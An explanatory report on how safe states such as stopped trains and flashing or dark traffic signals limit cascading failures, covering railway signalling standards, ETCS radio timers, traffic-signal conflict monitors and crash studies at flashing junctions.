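# Safe states in transport control: how stopping trains and flashing signals limit cascading failures

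## What is a safe state, and how could it limit a cascade?

A safe state is a condition that a system can enter after a failure and then hold without unacceptable risk of harm. A train that loses its signal can stop, and once stopped, it no longer depends on the failed equipment. An aircraft that loses its flight controls has no such option, because it must still be flown until it lands.

Railway engineers design signalling so that foreseeable failures stop the train. Traffic engineers similarly design road signals that can fall back to fixed timing or flashing lights. These fallbacks protect people where the equipment fails, and they may also affect the rest of the system. When one failure can cause another, a part that stops safely may end the chain, but it may also block everything queuing behind it.

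### Safe, fail-safe and fail-operational

The broadest definition comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard on functional safety. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. The standard, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), defines a safe state as the "state of the EUC when safety is achieved". The EUC, or equipment under control, is the machine, plant or vehicle that could do the damage, as distinct from the electronics that control it. Safety means freedom from unacceptable risk, so a safe state may still carry some risk, as long as people accept it.

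*EN 50129* (2026), the European railway standard for safety-related electronic signalling, defines a safe state as a "condition which continues to preserve safety". A brief halt would not qualify if the train then rolled away. CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards committee, used the same wording in the draft of this edition that it circulated in November 2024. The draft also describes a fail-safe system as one "able to enter or remain in a safe state" when it fails, such as a signal that turns red when it loses its input. IEC 61508 does not explicitly use the concept of fail-safe, but the IEC lets designers apply it if they meet the standard's other requirements.

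CENELEC presents its railway standards as the rail sector's equivalent of IEC 61508 and asks for no further check against it. But in *An IEC 61508 Viewpoint on the Safety Assessment of Railway Control Systems*, Fowler and Graebner (2023) say they have found no evidence to justify this for today's increasingly automated railways. In their worked example, an imaginary metro, the equipment under control is the movement of trains around the network. On that reading, the safe state is a condition of the traffic as a whole, so no single computer can have one by itself.

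Kopetz (2011) writes in *The Real-Time Environment* that whether a computer-controlled system is fail-safe depends on the object being controlled. A railway is fail-safe because staff or equipment can set all signals to red and stop the trains. Where no safe state exists, as in aircraft flight control, the computer must be fail-operational, meaning that it continues to provide at least a minimum of service after a failure.

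Many machines fall between the train, which can stop safely, and the aircraft, which cannot stop in flight. Koopman and Wagner, in *Transportation CPS Safety Challenges*, judge that shutting down on failure works well for trains and elevators and is safe much of the time for cars. They add that even an aircraft is made largely of parts that shut down when they fail. One jet engine can stop in flight because another can keep the aircraft flying.

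In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found that many publications used "fail-operational" or "fail-safe" without defining either term, and that automotive standards mostly left them undefined too. To address this, they proposed a score, o(f), for how a system behaves under a particular combination of faults f.

| o(f) | Is the system in a safe state? | Does it still do its job? | Term |
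|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Fail-operational at full performance, fail-degraded below it |
| 0 | Yes | No | Fail-safe |
| −1 | No | Either | Fail-unsafe |

Because a system is rated for a particular combination of faults, it can be fail-safe against one fault and unsafe against another. The rating also depends on which parts are counted as the system. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a steering system with two electric motors. If one motor fails and exerts no torque, that motor is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the second motor can supply all the required torque, and fail-degraded if it supplies less but still enough to drive safely.

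Fail-degraded behaviour corresponds to what railway staff call degraded mode, which is reduced operation between normal service and a full stop. A train moving slowly on a signaller's spoken instruction is in degraded mode, and so is a car whose engine is limited to a low speed so that the driver can get home. Stolte and colleagues reserve "fail-operational" for systems that lose no performance. Kopetz's wider sense, which requires only a minimum of service, is more useful for comparing transport with other sectors.

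### Failures that stop and failures that spread

Railway engineers also classify failures by whether protection remains. The European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Right side failure* (2023) defines the term as any failure that leaves the normal level of protection intact, such as a signal stuck at red on a clear line. A wrong-side failure removes protection without causing a stop, as when a signal shows green with a train standing just beyond it. Britain's rail regulator, ORR, says accidents caused by signalling equipment failure are rare but can be catastrophic, so it wants railways to investigate every wrong-side failure thoroughly. Its *Signalling system evolution and historical context* gives the December 1988 accident at Clapham Junction as an example and notes that fallible people design, install, test and repair the equipment.

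A protected wrong-side failure is a middle case. ERA's *Protected wrong side failure* (2023) describes it as a failure in which another part of the signalling still gives acceptable protection. A signal whose red lamp has gone out would be an example, if the signal before it holds trains back.

A common-cause failure is one event that makes many units fail or stop at the same time, such as a power cut that darkens every traffic signal in a district. These events surprise designers because, under CENELEC's definition, the units would otherwise count as independent of one another. In a cascade, one failure or stop causes a chain of others beyond the place where it began. For example, a train halted at a junction holds up the train behind it, which then misses its turn at the next junction.

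A safe state might interrupt a cascade, but it helps much less against failures with a common cause. If a hundred units share one power supply and it fails, they will all enter their safe states together.

### Tight coupling, and how a stop can break a chain

How easily a failure spreads depends on what the sociologist Charles Perrow called coupling, an idea he developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* describes a tightly coupled system as one in which nobody can delay or reorder steps, there is only one way to reach the goal, and supplies, equipment and staff have little slack. Designers must build in any spare capacity beforehand. When part of a dam gives way, for example, nobody can isolate the damage, and other parts fail in turn. A loosely coupled system leaves room to wait and improvise, as when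 a university finds a substitute for an absent teacher.

Perrow's theory concerns two properties of systems, coupling and interactive complexity, which is the tendency of separate failures to combine in ways that no designer or operator anticipated. The Three Mile Island accident involved four failures. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the staff could easily have handled any one of them on its own. Perrow concludes that systems high in both properties will eventually have serious accidents, however hard people try to prevent them.

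Perrow describes tightly coupled processes as ones that "happen very fast and can't be turned off", in a passage from his original book quoted in Collins's *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*. *Normal Accidents*, a summary by the US health research agency AHRQ, emphasizes that once such a process has begun, it has to finish within a certain period. A safe state changes these features by giving operators a way to turn the process off before it finishes.

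If the control computer of a moving train crashes, a watchdog can stop the train. Kopetz describes this common safeguard as a separate device that monitors the computer for a regular signal that it is working. If the signal does not arrive on time, the watchdog forces the controlled object into its safe state, which for the train means braking to a stop. A stationary train has no kinetic energy to cause damage, and further computer errors, including wrong commands, make no difference as long as the brakes stay on. Stopping also gives the staff time to understand the failure, whereas in a tightly coupled plant the next failure may arrive before anyone has understood the last one.

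This reasoning holds only for a state that needs no further control. IEC notes that some safe states exist only while something continuously controls the equipment. In those cases, a second failure can restart the cascade. At Three Mile Island, much of the core melted after the reactor had shut down, because the fuel was still giving off heat and needed cooling.

Perrow was sceptical of safeguards, since each one adds parts that can fail. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept this as a criticism of redundancy. They cite the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off in 1966 and blocked the coolant. But they call Perrow too pessimistic, because engineers can also make a system simpler or loosen its connections. For example, air traffic controllers work in separate sectors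 and keep aircraft well apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake.

The two sides agree more than the dispute suggests. Perrow's own entry cites air traffic control as a system whose coupling was successfully loosened, and lists looser coupling among the remedies for dangerous systems. A stop that needs no control belongs with those remedies. However, the watchdog that triggers the stop adds another part, which can trip when nothing is wrong.

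### Four tests

This report uses four tests to judge whether a safe state limits a cascade in a given case. The tests are a way to organize the evidence, not an industry standard, but the first three are similar to topics in EN 50129, whose annex on managing faults covers detection, the time needed to act and retention of the safe state.

Something must detect the failure. Kopetz requires the computer in a fail-safe system to detect an error, once it has occurred, with a probability close to one. A complete crash is easy to notice, but wrong output from a computer that still seems to be running is harder, and Koopman and Wagner point out that many faults are of this kind. Designers therefore run redundant hardware whose parts check each other and force a shutdown when they disagree. According to Fowler and Graebner, the two kinds of failure also affect risk differently, because a protection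 system that does nothing reduces risk by less than it should, while one that operates incorrectly adds a new risk.

The system must also reach the safe state in time. CENELEC defines two intervals that matter here. Fault detection time runs from the failure to its discovery. Negation time runs from the discovery until the safe state is in force. Their sum has to be smaller than the time the failure needs to do harm:

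fault detection time + negation time < time to harm

If the safe state is a train at rest, negation time includes the braking. At 108 km/h, a train travels 30 metres for every second before the brakes begin to act. Fast control loops allow far less time. Kopetz wants errors detected within about one sampling interval of the fastest critical loop, so a controller that reads its sensors a hundred times a second has roughly a hundredth of a second to detect an error.

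Third, the system must be able to stay in the state without causing harm until someone fixes the problem. Some of the definitions that Stolte and colleagues collected require a system to stay in its safe state until it receives an outside reset. A car can pass the first two tests and fail this one. Koopman and Wagner describe an engine that shuts down as the car accelerates onto a highway with no shoulder. The car detects the fault and stops quickly, but in a place where stopping is dangerous.

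The last test is whether the state remains tolerable when many units enter it at once. Stolte and colleagues argue that nobody can judge a safe state without looking at neighbouring systems, since other road users have to adapt to an automated vehicle that pulls over after a fault. One such vehicle is a nuisance, but several hundred on the same evening could close the streets to ambulances. The definitions in IEC 61508 and EN 50129 cover the condition of a system but not how many others are in the same condition, so a design could satisfy them without anyone having examined this.

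### Limiting harm and limiting disruption

Safe states can limit physical harm without limiting disruption, meaning delay and lost service.

CENELEC's definitions separate harm from loss of service. In the international vocabulary that CENELEC drew on, an event that results in "loss of a system or service" counts as an accident. CENELEC removed that phrase and left only harm, which it defines as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. If every train in a country stood at a red signal for a day, with nobody hurt and nothing damaged, that would not be an accident under EN 50129.

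Railways buy the two kinds of protection separately. Koopman and Wagner observe that the backup computers in rail systems are there to improve up-time, not safety. Kopetz reaches the same result from the watchdog: if a late computer always leads to a safe stop, then punctual computing serves only availability, the share of time in which the system is ready for use. With constant failure and repair rates,

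availability = mean time to failure ÷ (mean time to failure + mean time to repair)

A signalling unit that fails once in 10,000 hours and needs two hours to repair is available 99.98 per cent of the time, but a network with 1,000 such units will have a failure about every ten hours. If these are all right-side failures, the network will record no unsafe failures, even though trains stop somewhere on it every day.

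The two aims can also conflict. A detector set to miss almost nothing will cause more unnecessary stops. Koopman and Wagner give the example of software that detects pedestrians in city traffic, with a limit of one serious failure, such as missing a child in a crosswalk, in ten million hours. They think it would be exceedingly difficult to meet that limit without an unacceptable number of stops at empty crosswalks.

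## How does a railway turn a control failure into a stopped train?

Railway engineers design signalling so that a train's permission to move depends on a continuous electric current or sustained air pressure. If either fails, the signal turns red or the brakes come on. The idea dates from the early 1870s. Modern train control replaces much of the wiring with radio messages but follows the same principle, with one exception that needs a timer.

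### From the rails to the signal

A signalling system must first detect whether a stretch of line is empty. The track circuit, which the American engineer William Robinson patented in 1872, uses the rails themselves to do this. Engineers divide the line into sections separated by insulated joints. At one end of a section, a power supply puts a low voltage across the two rails. At the other end, the rails connect to the coil of a relay, an electrically operated switch. While the section is empty, current runs along one rail, through the coil and back along the other. This keeps the relay energised, which indicates that the section is clear.

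When a train enters a section of track, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and give the current an easier path. Too little current then reaches the relay's coil, so the relay releases, which indicates "occupied". A dead power supply or a severed cable has the same effect, and so usually does a rail that breaks right through. The circuit needs no separate fault detector because all of these events call for keeping trains out. Robinson had first tried the reverse arrangement, in which an arriving train energised the relay, but a flat battery then made an occupied section look empty.

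Many newer lines use axle counters, which compare the number of wheels entering a section with the number leaving it. They cannot detect a broken rail, but they too show "occupied" after losing power, until someone resets them.

All this depends on the relay releasing when the current stops. Signalling engineers use a special type called the vital relay. Its coil lifts a hinged piece of iron, the armature, which falls under its own weight when the current stops. The design relies on gravity because a return spring could break. Makers also pair metal contacts with carbon ones, because a surge of current could weld two metal contacts together and leave the relay stuck at "clear". These measures make wrong-side failures very rare but do not rule them out, and they do not help when a train's wheels make poor contact with rusty rails.

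The relay's contacts feed into the interlocking, the logic that prevents signals and points from being set for conflicting train routes. Points are the movable rails that send a train one way or the other. In an interlocking built from relays, the current that clears a signal must pass through a long series of contacts. Each contact closes only if a condition holds: a section of the route is clear, a set of points is locked in the right position, or no conflicting route is in use. If any contact is open, the signal stays red.

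In this arrangement, each condition that engineers add makes the signal safer but also adds another way to stop trains for no reason. Suppose a circuit has 20 contacts, and each one wrongly opens once in a million hours. The signal will fail to red about once in 50,000 hours, or a little under six years. A large station may have hundreds of signals, so it could have dozens of these failures a year.

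The red light is the weak point because it needs power to show "stop". Old semaphore signals had a weighted arm that dropped to "stop" if the wire broke. A lamp goes dark when it loses power, so railway rules require drivers to treat a dark signal as red.

### From the signal to the brake

On a line with only lineside signals, a red light stops a train only if the driver brakes. Some metros add a mechanical device called a train stop. A spring raises an arm beside the track, and power has to hold the arm down to let a train pass. If a train passes a red signal, the raised arm strikes a valve under the train, which applies the brakes.

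The brakes follow the same principle as the relay, though George Westinghouse's first air brake, of 1869, did not. The driver applied it by sending compressed air down a pipe, so a burst hose left the train without brakes. His automatic brake of 1872 reversed this. The locomotive keeps a pipe along the whole train under pressure, today usually at about 5 bar, and the pipe fills an air reservoir on each vehicle. When the pressure in the pipe falls, a valve on each vehicle lets air from the reservoir into a cylinder, which applies the brake. The driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe. Air also escapes if a hose bursts or the train separates, and in either case the whole train brakes.

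Some railways adopted such brakes only when the law required them. At Armagh in Ireland in 1889, a crew divided a train that had stalled on a hill. Its brakes worked only while the carriages were connected to the engine, and the rear portion ran back down the hill into the following train, killing about 80 people. Parliament made automatic brakes compulsory on passenger trains within months.

An automatic train protection system stops a train through the air brake pipe. It supplies current to a valve that stays closed only while the current flows, so a computer can apply the brakes by cutting the current, and a power failure also applies them. Air brakes stop a train reliably, but their reservoirs leak, so they may not hold it on a slope for many hours. Crews therefore also apply mechanical brakes to parked trains.

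### A track circuit fails ahead of a train at 160 km/h

The chain works well if the train is far enough away when the failure occurs. For example, on a line with signals every 1,100 metres and a speed limit of 160 km/h (44.4 metres per second), each signal can show green, two yellows, one yellow or red, in order of increasing restriction. The signals are all showing green when the power supply to the track circuit just beyond signal 4 fails.

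| Signal | Distance to signal 4 | Before the failure | After the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,300 m | Green | Green |
| 2 | 2,200 m | Green | Two yellows |
| 3 | 1,100 m | Green | One yellow |
| 4 | 0 m | Green | Red |

Suppose the driver starts braking three seconds after reaching signal 2, and the train slows by 0.5 metres per second every second. The distance it needs is

speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 44.4 × 3 + 44.4² ÷ (2 × 0.5) ≈ 2,110 metres

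so it stops about 90 metres short of signal 4. Engineers space the signals to make this work: the distance from the first warning to the red must exceed the braking distance of the trains using the line.

If the circuit instead fails just after the train has passed signal 2 at green, the driver will get no warning until signal 3 comes into view. If it comes into view 300 metres ahead, the train has 1,400 metres left, and it will pass the red signal at about 96 km/h and stop some 700 metres beyond it. This does no harm if a power supply has failed and the line is empty. If the circuit failed because a rail had just broken, the train would run over the break. Lineside signals give a train much less protection against obstructions that appear after it has passed the last point from which it could stop than against those already there.

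Once the train has stopped at signal 4, the driver calls the signaller, whose display shows only that the section is occupied. The signaller must confirm that the whole of the previous train has left the section and that any points on the route are locked in the right position. The signaller may authorise the driver to pass the red signal only after making these checks. The driver must then go slowly enough to stop short of anything visible on the line, and also watches the track because nobody has yet ruled out a broken rail.

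This is degraded mode, and the low speed replaces some of the protection the signals normally give. DB Netz's *Übersicht der nationalen Werte für ETCS* (2022), the infrastructure operator's list of national settings, lists a limit of 40 km/h for such running on sight on German main lines under the European train control system. At that speed, the train in the example can stop in about 160 metres. It takes 99 seconds instead of 25 to cover 1,100 metres, so the trains behind have to wait.

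### Permission to move, by radio

The European Train Control System (ETCS) moves the signals into the driver's cab and connects them to the brakes. In ETCS Level 2, a trackside computer called the radio block centre receives the state of the routes from the interlocking. It then sends each train a movement authority, which is permission to run only as far as a stated point. Transponders between the rails, called balises, give the train fixed reference points for its position.

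The authority has an end from the start, so the train needs no further message in order to stop. The computer on board works backwards from the end point to find how fast the train may be going at each place before it. ETF's *ERTMS Appendix 2 Glossary* (2019), from the European Transport Workers' Federation, calls the result a braking curve, a curve of speed against distance that the equipment supervises. In its simplest form the curve is

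maximum speed = √(2 × deceleration × distance to the end of the authority)

With the deceleration used above, a train 1,000 metres from its end point may run at no more than 114 km/h. In practice, the safe deceleration varies with speed, position, gradient and the train's brakes, and the on-board unit has to calculate several braking curves. *A Subset of Requirements for Benchmarking of Tools* describes these requirements, and comes from openETCS, a project to develop open software for the system. If the train approaches the limit, the equipment first warns the driver and then applies the brakes.

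An authority can also shrink, because parts of it may have timers. If the train does not enter a timed part in time, the on-board computer deletes that part from the authority, and the interlocking can then safely assign the track to another train. The train and the trackside each run their own clock, so the permission lapses even if no message gets through.

Sometimes the radio block centre has to withdraw an authority before it expires, for example because a track circuit has just failed on the stretch of track the authority covers. *Overall ETCS* (2024), a design guideline from the ERTMS Users Group, an association of European railways, lists five ways to stop a train or shorten its authority. An unconditional emergency stop brakes the train at once, wherever it is. A co-operative shortening takes effect only if the on-board computer finds that the train can still stop in time. The other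 three are a conditional emergency stop, a new and shorter authority, and a temporary speed limit of zero.

These messages help the train that had just passed signal 2. If the message arrived, the driver would learn of the failure within seconds instead of at signal 3, and would have nearly all of the 2,200 metres left for braking. If radio delay and reaction together took three seconds, the train would stop just short of the failed section instead of 700 metres beyond signal 4.

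### When the messages stop arriving

UNISIG, the consortium of companies that make the equipment, writes in *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (2023) that the specification arranges messages from the trackside so that losing one does not create a hazard under normal conditions. Most messages extend a train's authority to move, and a train that misses an extension stops earlier. But if the lost message shortens the authority or orders an emergency stop, the train keeps a permission that the message was meant to withdraw.

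UNISIG sets no numerical target for this case because it depends on the quality of the radio network, which is outside the specification. It leaves each railway to add protection where necessary, by using acknowledgements or supervising the radio link. If a train never acknowledges an emergency stop, the missing acknowledgement at least alerts the trackside that something is wrong.

Supervision of the link depends on a timer called T_NVCONTACT. *T_NVCONTACT*, an entry in ERA's vocabulary for the European infrastructure register, defines it as the longest time a train may go without a safe message from the radio block centre before it reacts. NV stands for "national value", since each country sets its own. In Germany it is 40 seconds. DB Netz counts from when the radio block centre created the last message received, so a message that takes ten seconds to arrive leaves only 30 seconds on the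 timer.

The specification permits three reactions when the time runs out, as European Railway Agency's *Degraded situations (DEG)*, a chapter of the ETCS driver's handbook, explains:

- a train trip, which applies the emergency brake and brings the train to a stand
- the service brake, which is the ordinary brake and acts more gently
- no reaction.

Germany uses the service brake. The timer does not run out in places the railway has identified in advance as having no radio coverage.

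Even with "no reaction", the train keeps its authority and braking curve, so it still stops at the end of the authority if no extension arrives. Short gaps in coverage do not stop trains, but the railway gives up protection against a lost message withdrawing the train's authority.

The German setting is a compromise between these two risks. At 160 km/h, a train covers almost 1.8 kilometres in 40 seconds and then needs nearly 2 kilometres more to stop, at the deceleration assumed earlier. In the worst case, it could travel about 3.8 kilometres after the trackside had withdrawn its permission to proceed, if its authority extended that far. A ten-second timer would cut this to about 2.4 kilometres but would also stop trains for many more brief interruptions. No timer setting can keep trains moving when the radio network goes down, as in Germany's 2026 outage.

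If contact returns while the service brake is acting, a new and consistent message releases the brake. Otherwise the train stops and, unless it has received a new authority by then, the on-board computer shortens the old one to the train's current position. The driver may not go further without the signaller's authorisation. After a train trip, the handbook requires the signaller to decide first whether the train may move, then whether it needs restrictions. The signaller must then revoke any emergency stop or written instruction still in force before authorising the driver to restart.

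On German lines, the equipment also applies the brakes if a train that should be standing still rolls more than five metres. This works only while the brakes have air and the computer has power.

### One dangerous failure in 114,000 years

Computers lack the relay's tendency to fail in one direction. A faulty processor may wrongly allow a train to proceed as easily as it may wrongly stop one. Designers therefore have to show that dangerous errors are rare enough, even with redundant processors.

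Railway standards set a tolerable hazard rate, the highest acceptable frequency of a dangerous failure. They group the requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The highest, SIL 4, covers functions whose tolerable failure rate is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour. Below these four levels, CENELEC requires only "basic integrity" from safety-related functions that can tolerate at least 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, or about one every eleven years of continuous operation.

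For ETCS, UNISIG sets the limit at the strict end of SIL 4. The dangerous event is a train exceeding the safe speed or distance that the system has received. The on-board equipment may cause this no more than 10⁻⁹ times per hour, and the same limit applies to the trackside equipment in the area a train visits on a typical journey. A third of each limit covers faults in the transmission between the two.

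One failure in 10⁹ hours is one in about 114,000 years for a single train that never stops running. A large fleet accumulates hours much faster. If 10,000 trains each run for 5,000 hours a year, they run for 50 million hours in total, and on-board equipment that only just meets this rate will produce one dangerous failure every 20 years. Many of these failures will injure nobody, because the track beyond where the train should have stopped will often be empty.

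No supplier can demonstrate such a rate on a test track. Showing it with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a dangerous failure, or 60 years for that same fleet. UNISIG instead requires suppliers to trace how each of a long list of faults could lead to the dangerous event, and to prove that the combined rate stays within the limit. The figure therefore comes from analysis, and its accuracy depends on the list of faults and the assumptions behind it.

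It also leaves out the brakes, because ETCS only sends them commands. It excludes outside causes, such as equipment dragging along the track, and mistakes by drivers, signallers and maintenance staff that the system was not designed to catch. UNISIG warns that overall safety depends critically on the train data entered before departure. If someone enters better braking performance than the train has, a correctly working computer will calculate a curve that the train cannot follow. There is no figure for deliberate attacks, because nobody can estimate how often they will occur.

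The limits are far looser where the driver, rather than the system, is responsible for speed and distance. UNISIG then allows the system to fail to display a warning once in 10,000 hours, or a little more than a year of continuous running. Trains often run in such a mode when they move under a signaller's spoken authority after a failure. Safety then depends mainly on low speed and on the driver and signaller understanding each other.

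### Why rail suits a stop default

The rails steer a train as it brakes, so a control system that has lost everything except the brakes can still stop it in a place the signaller can identify. Because the train can move only along the track, a single number, the distance to the end of its movement authority, is enough to define where it may go. This keeps the permission simple to give and to withdraw.

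Railways have to keep a clear stretch of line ahead of every train, however they handle equipment failures, because a driver at 160 km/h cannot see the full distance needed to stop. This enforced spacing also protects a train that stops unexpectedly. Its wheels keep the track circuit occupied, which keeps the signal behind it at red. A car that stops in a traffic lane, by contrast, depends on the drivers behind noticing it.

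Passengers can usually wait, too. A stationary train shelters them, and standing still does not make their situation worse in the first few minutes. This advantage weakens with time, particularly in a tunnel or in hot weather after the power has failed.

Finally, railways control which trains may start again and when. The European Railway Agency's handbook chapter *Other procedures (OTH)* allows a driver to leave only with an authorisation for train movement, even after a scheduled station stop. After an emergency call, drivers ordered to stop must remain standing until the signaller releases them, while others nearby continue on sight. This prevents a second accident caused by someone who assumes the danger has passed.

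Stopping trains also creates a queue for the signaller. If twelve trains have stopped and each needs five minutes of checks and conversation, the last one will wait an hour, even if the original fault took only a minute to repair.

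## What does a traffic signal do when its controller fails?

When a traffic signal's controller fails, the lights flash or go dark, and drivers decide among themselves who goes first. Traffic engineers chose this safe state because it lets traffic keep moving. A railway can hold its trains at red while staff look for a fault, but if a city turned every traffic light red, drivers would soon give up waiting and cross on their own judgement.

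### From adaptive control to a dark signal

Most signals have other fallbacks before flashing. In a city with area-wide adaptive control, a central computer uses counts from detectors in the road to continually adjust the length and timing of green lights. A controller in a roadside cabinet at each junction carries out these timings.

| Step | What triggers it | How the junction runs |
|---|---|---|
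| Adaptive control | Normal operation | The central computer adjusts the timings to the traffic |
| Stored plan | The central computer or the link to it fails | The local controller uses a plan for the time of day, or its own detectors |
| Flashing | A monitor in the cabinet detects a dangerous fault | Drivers follow flashing red or yellow lights |
| Dark | The power fails and any backup battery runs out | Drivers follow the general rules of the road |

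Losing the central link is the mildest of these failures. Neighbouring signals on stored plans stay coordinated as long as their clocks are synchronised, and most drivers notice only longer waits. But a plan based on average traffic cannot adapt to a crash or a football match.

A signal can also go dark without flashing first. An ice storm in Austin, Texas, cut either communications or power to about 40 per cent of the city's signals, according to Austin Monitor's *Dark traffic signals lead to havoc hazards across Austin* (2023). At the peak, 118 were completely dark.

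### The monitor in the cabinet

The malfunction management unit, called a conflict monitor in older cabinets, switches a faulty signal to flashing. It is separate from the controller and measures the voltages on the lamp circuits, so it does not depend on the controller to report its own faults. NEMA's *Traffic Control Systems* (1989), an American manufacturers' standard, specifies how the older units work. NEMA no longer recommends the standard for new designs, but newer units follow the same principles.

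The monitor reads the voltages at the terminals where the lamp wires leave the cabinet. It treats a green, yellow or walk light as on above 25 volts and off below 15. It then compares the lights that are on with the permitted combinations, which are set on a removable circuit card. A technician solders a short wire onto the card for each pair of traffic movements that may run together, and the monitor treats every other pair as a conflict. NEMA's example has eight movements, which make 28 possible pairs, and only eight of these have a wire. If a wire breaks, the junction will flash unnecessarily, but no conflicting pair will become permitted.

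The monitor must trip if two conflicting movements have a green, yellow or walk light at the same time for 450 milliseconds or more. It must not trip for an overlap shorter than 200 milliseconds, and it may or may not trip for one between the two limits. A car at 50 km/h travels about six metres in 450 milliseconds, so few drivers would have time to act on a false green before it disappeared.

When the monitor trips, it releases a relay that connects the lamps to a separate flasher. Like the vital relay on a railway, this relay needs power to stay in its normal position, so the junction also flashes if the monitor loses power. According to NEMA, the monitor also trips if a movement has no light at all for a full second, or if the cabinet's 24-volt supply drops below 18 volts.

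After a conflict or a missing red light, the monitor stays in lock-out, a protective shutdown that lasts until the unit is reset, normally by a technician pressing a button on its front. A power cut does not clear the fault, because otherwise a brief cut could restart a controller that had just shown two conflicting greens. Low-voltage faults clear automatically when the voltage recovers. If the power has only failed and returned, the signal flashes for four to ten seconds and then restarts.

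Newer units check for more faults. The Iowa Department of Transportation's *Special Provisions for Traffic Signalization* (2016), a specification for a project in Pottawattamie County, requires a unit that also detects a red and a green on the same signal, or a yellow that is too short. The unit compares the lamp voltages with the controller's data on what it is displaying, and trips after ten consecutive mismatches. It can also act as a watchdog for the controller, with a time limit of about 1.5 seconds.

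A monitor can still develop a wrong-side failure, in which it no longer detects conflicts but seems to be working. City of Toronto's *Conflict Monitor Check Procedure* (2012) describes a test in which a police officer directs traffic while a technician applies mains voltage to each conflicting light in turn and checks that the monitor trips. The city warns that a monitor may pass even if it has faulty voltage thresholds or misbehaves in extreme temperatures. No check inside the cabinet can reveal that a truck has knocked a signal head round to face the wrong street.

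### Bad timing, but no conflicting greens

Iowa DOT's specification requires the controller to work with the adaptive control system that the city of Council Bluffs already uses. The adaptive software can change the timings, but it does not control the monitor. If the software caused two conflicting greens, the monitor would switch the signals to flashing about half a second later.

The same limit would apply to a learned controller, one trained on data. It could still time the greens badly, for instance by giving a busy road five seconds and an empty one a minute, and the monitor would not react.

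This protection works because engineers can list the forbidden combinations in advance and detect them with a voltmeter, whatever the traffic is doing. Few other learned controllers have a danger so easy to define. Some signals now also broadcast their state to nearby vehicles by radio, which could also give drivers a false green. Iteris' *Process Signal Control Conflict Monitoring*, part of a US reference design for connected roads, therefore has the monitor compare the broadcast with the lights. If the two don't match, the signal starts flashing and stops broadcasting.

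### Who goes first at a flashing or dark signal

*Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026), the California transport department's version of the national rules, requires every signal to have an independent flasher that keeps working even if a technician removes both the controller and the monitor. During flashing operation, nearly all green lights go dark, and the remaining lights follow one of two patterns.

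In all-red flash, every driver must stop and then take turns, as at an all-way stop. In yellow-red flash, drivers on the main road may continue with caution, while those on the side road must stop and wait for a gap. Caltrans allows flashing yellow on more than one approach only if those approaches do not conflict. Texas typically uses yellow-red for planned flashing at night, but TxDOT's *Flashing Operation* tells engineers to use only all-red for malfunctions. It warns that mixing the two can confuse drivers who are used to all-red.

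A flashing red confuses drivers because they often cannot see whether the cross street has red or yellow. *Statistical Analysis of Crashes Occurring at Intersections in Malfunction Flash* (Watson, 2008) reports a 1980 federal survey in which only 33 per cent of drivers correctly answered that they could not know whether the cross traffic would stop, and 28 per cent believed it would.

Drivers' behaviour is just as mixed. Hunter, Jenior and colleagues (2011), in *Mode of flashing for malfunctioning traffic signals*, analysed traffic at 43 malfunctions in the Atlanta area. At some junctions where the main road had a flashing yellow and the side road a flashing red, more than 75 per cent of main-road drivers going straight ahead stopped, although they did not have to. Where all the lights flashed red, 10 to 20 per cent of drivers failed to stop, and many of them crept through or followed closely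 behind another car.

The switch to flashing is itself risky. When engineers schedule the switch, Caltrans requires a steady yellow before any green changes to red. But a monitor may start the flashing at any moment, so a green can turn directly into a flashing red. A driver too close to stop will run the light, like the train in the earlier example that had already passed its last warning.

In Germany, many signal posts also carry priority or give-way signs, which take effect if the lights fail, often with a flashing yellow light facing the side road. Where there are no signs, drivers give way to traffic from the right. Some towns use the same arrangement to switch their signals off at night. The signs need no power, and side-road drivers can see from them that main-road traffic will not stop for them.

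In Britain, signals generally go dark after a serious fault, and the Highway Code tells drivers to treat the junction as unmarked, which means nobody has priority. Many American states give drivers a definite rule for a dark signal. Oregon, for example, tells them to treat it as an all-way stop, where whoever stops first goes first. This rule relies on drivers noticing the unlit signal and agreeing on who arrived first, which proved difficult for robotaxis during a blackout in San Francisco.

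Unlike a red railway signal, none of these fallbacks keeps conflicting traffic apart. Where a road crosses a railway, engineers design the crossing to close the road when it fails, because a train cannot stop for a car or take turns with it. On typical American crossings, the gate arms drop under their own weight if the power fails and the backup battery runs out.

### Crashes at flashing and dark signals

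Planned night-time flashing happens when traffic is light, but a malfunction can start at rush hour. A blackout may turn off the signals across a whole district and also change how many people drive. Crash figures from one of these situations are therefore weak evidence about the others.

The evidence is strongest for planned flashing. Lan and Srinivasan (2013), in *Safety Evaluation of Discontinuing Late-Night Flash Operations at Signalized Intersections*, studied junctions in North Carolina where engineers had stopped using it. They compared crashes before and after the change at 57 of these junctions, using 395 junctions that still flashed at night as a reference. Their preferred model gave these reductions in late-night crashes:

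| Type of crash | Reduction after flashing ended |
|---|---|
| All crashes | 48% |
| Injury and fatal crashes | 53% |
| Frontal-impact crashes | 57% |

Two simpler models gave reductions of about 40 to 50 per cent. Engineers had chosen some of the junctions because of their crash history, and a junction with an unusually bad record tends to improve anyway. The researchers corrected for this, but they had no counts of night-time traffic.

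The pattern of flashing also seems to matter. Watson describes a 1980 federal study of 520 junctions in San Francisco that compared crashes during the hours of planned flashing with those at other times. Under yellow-red flash, right-angle crashes, in which one vehicle hits the side of another, rose from 0.13 to 0.40 per junction per year. The study found no significant difference under all-red flash.

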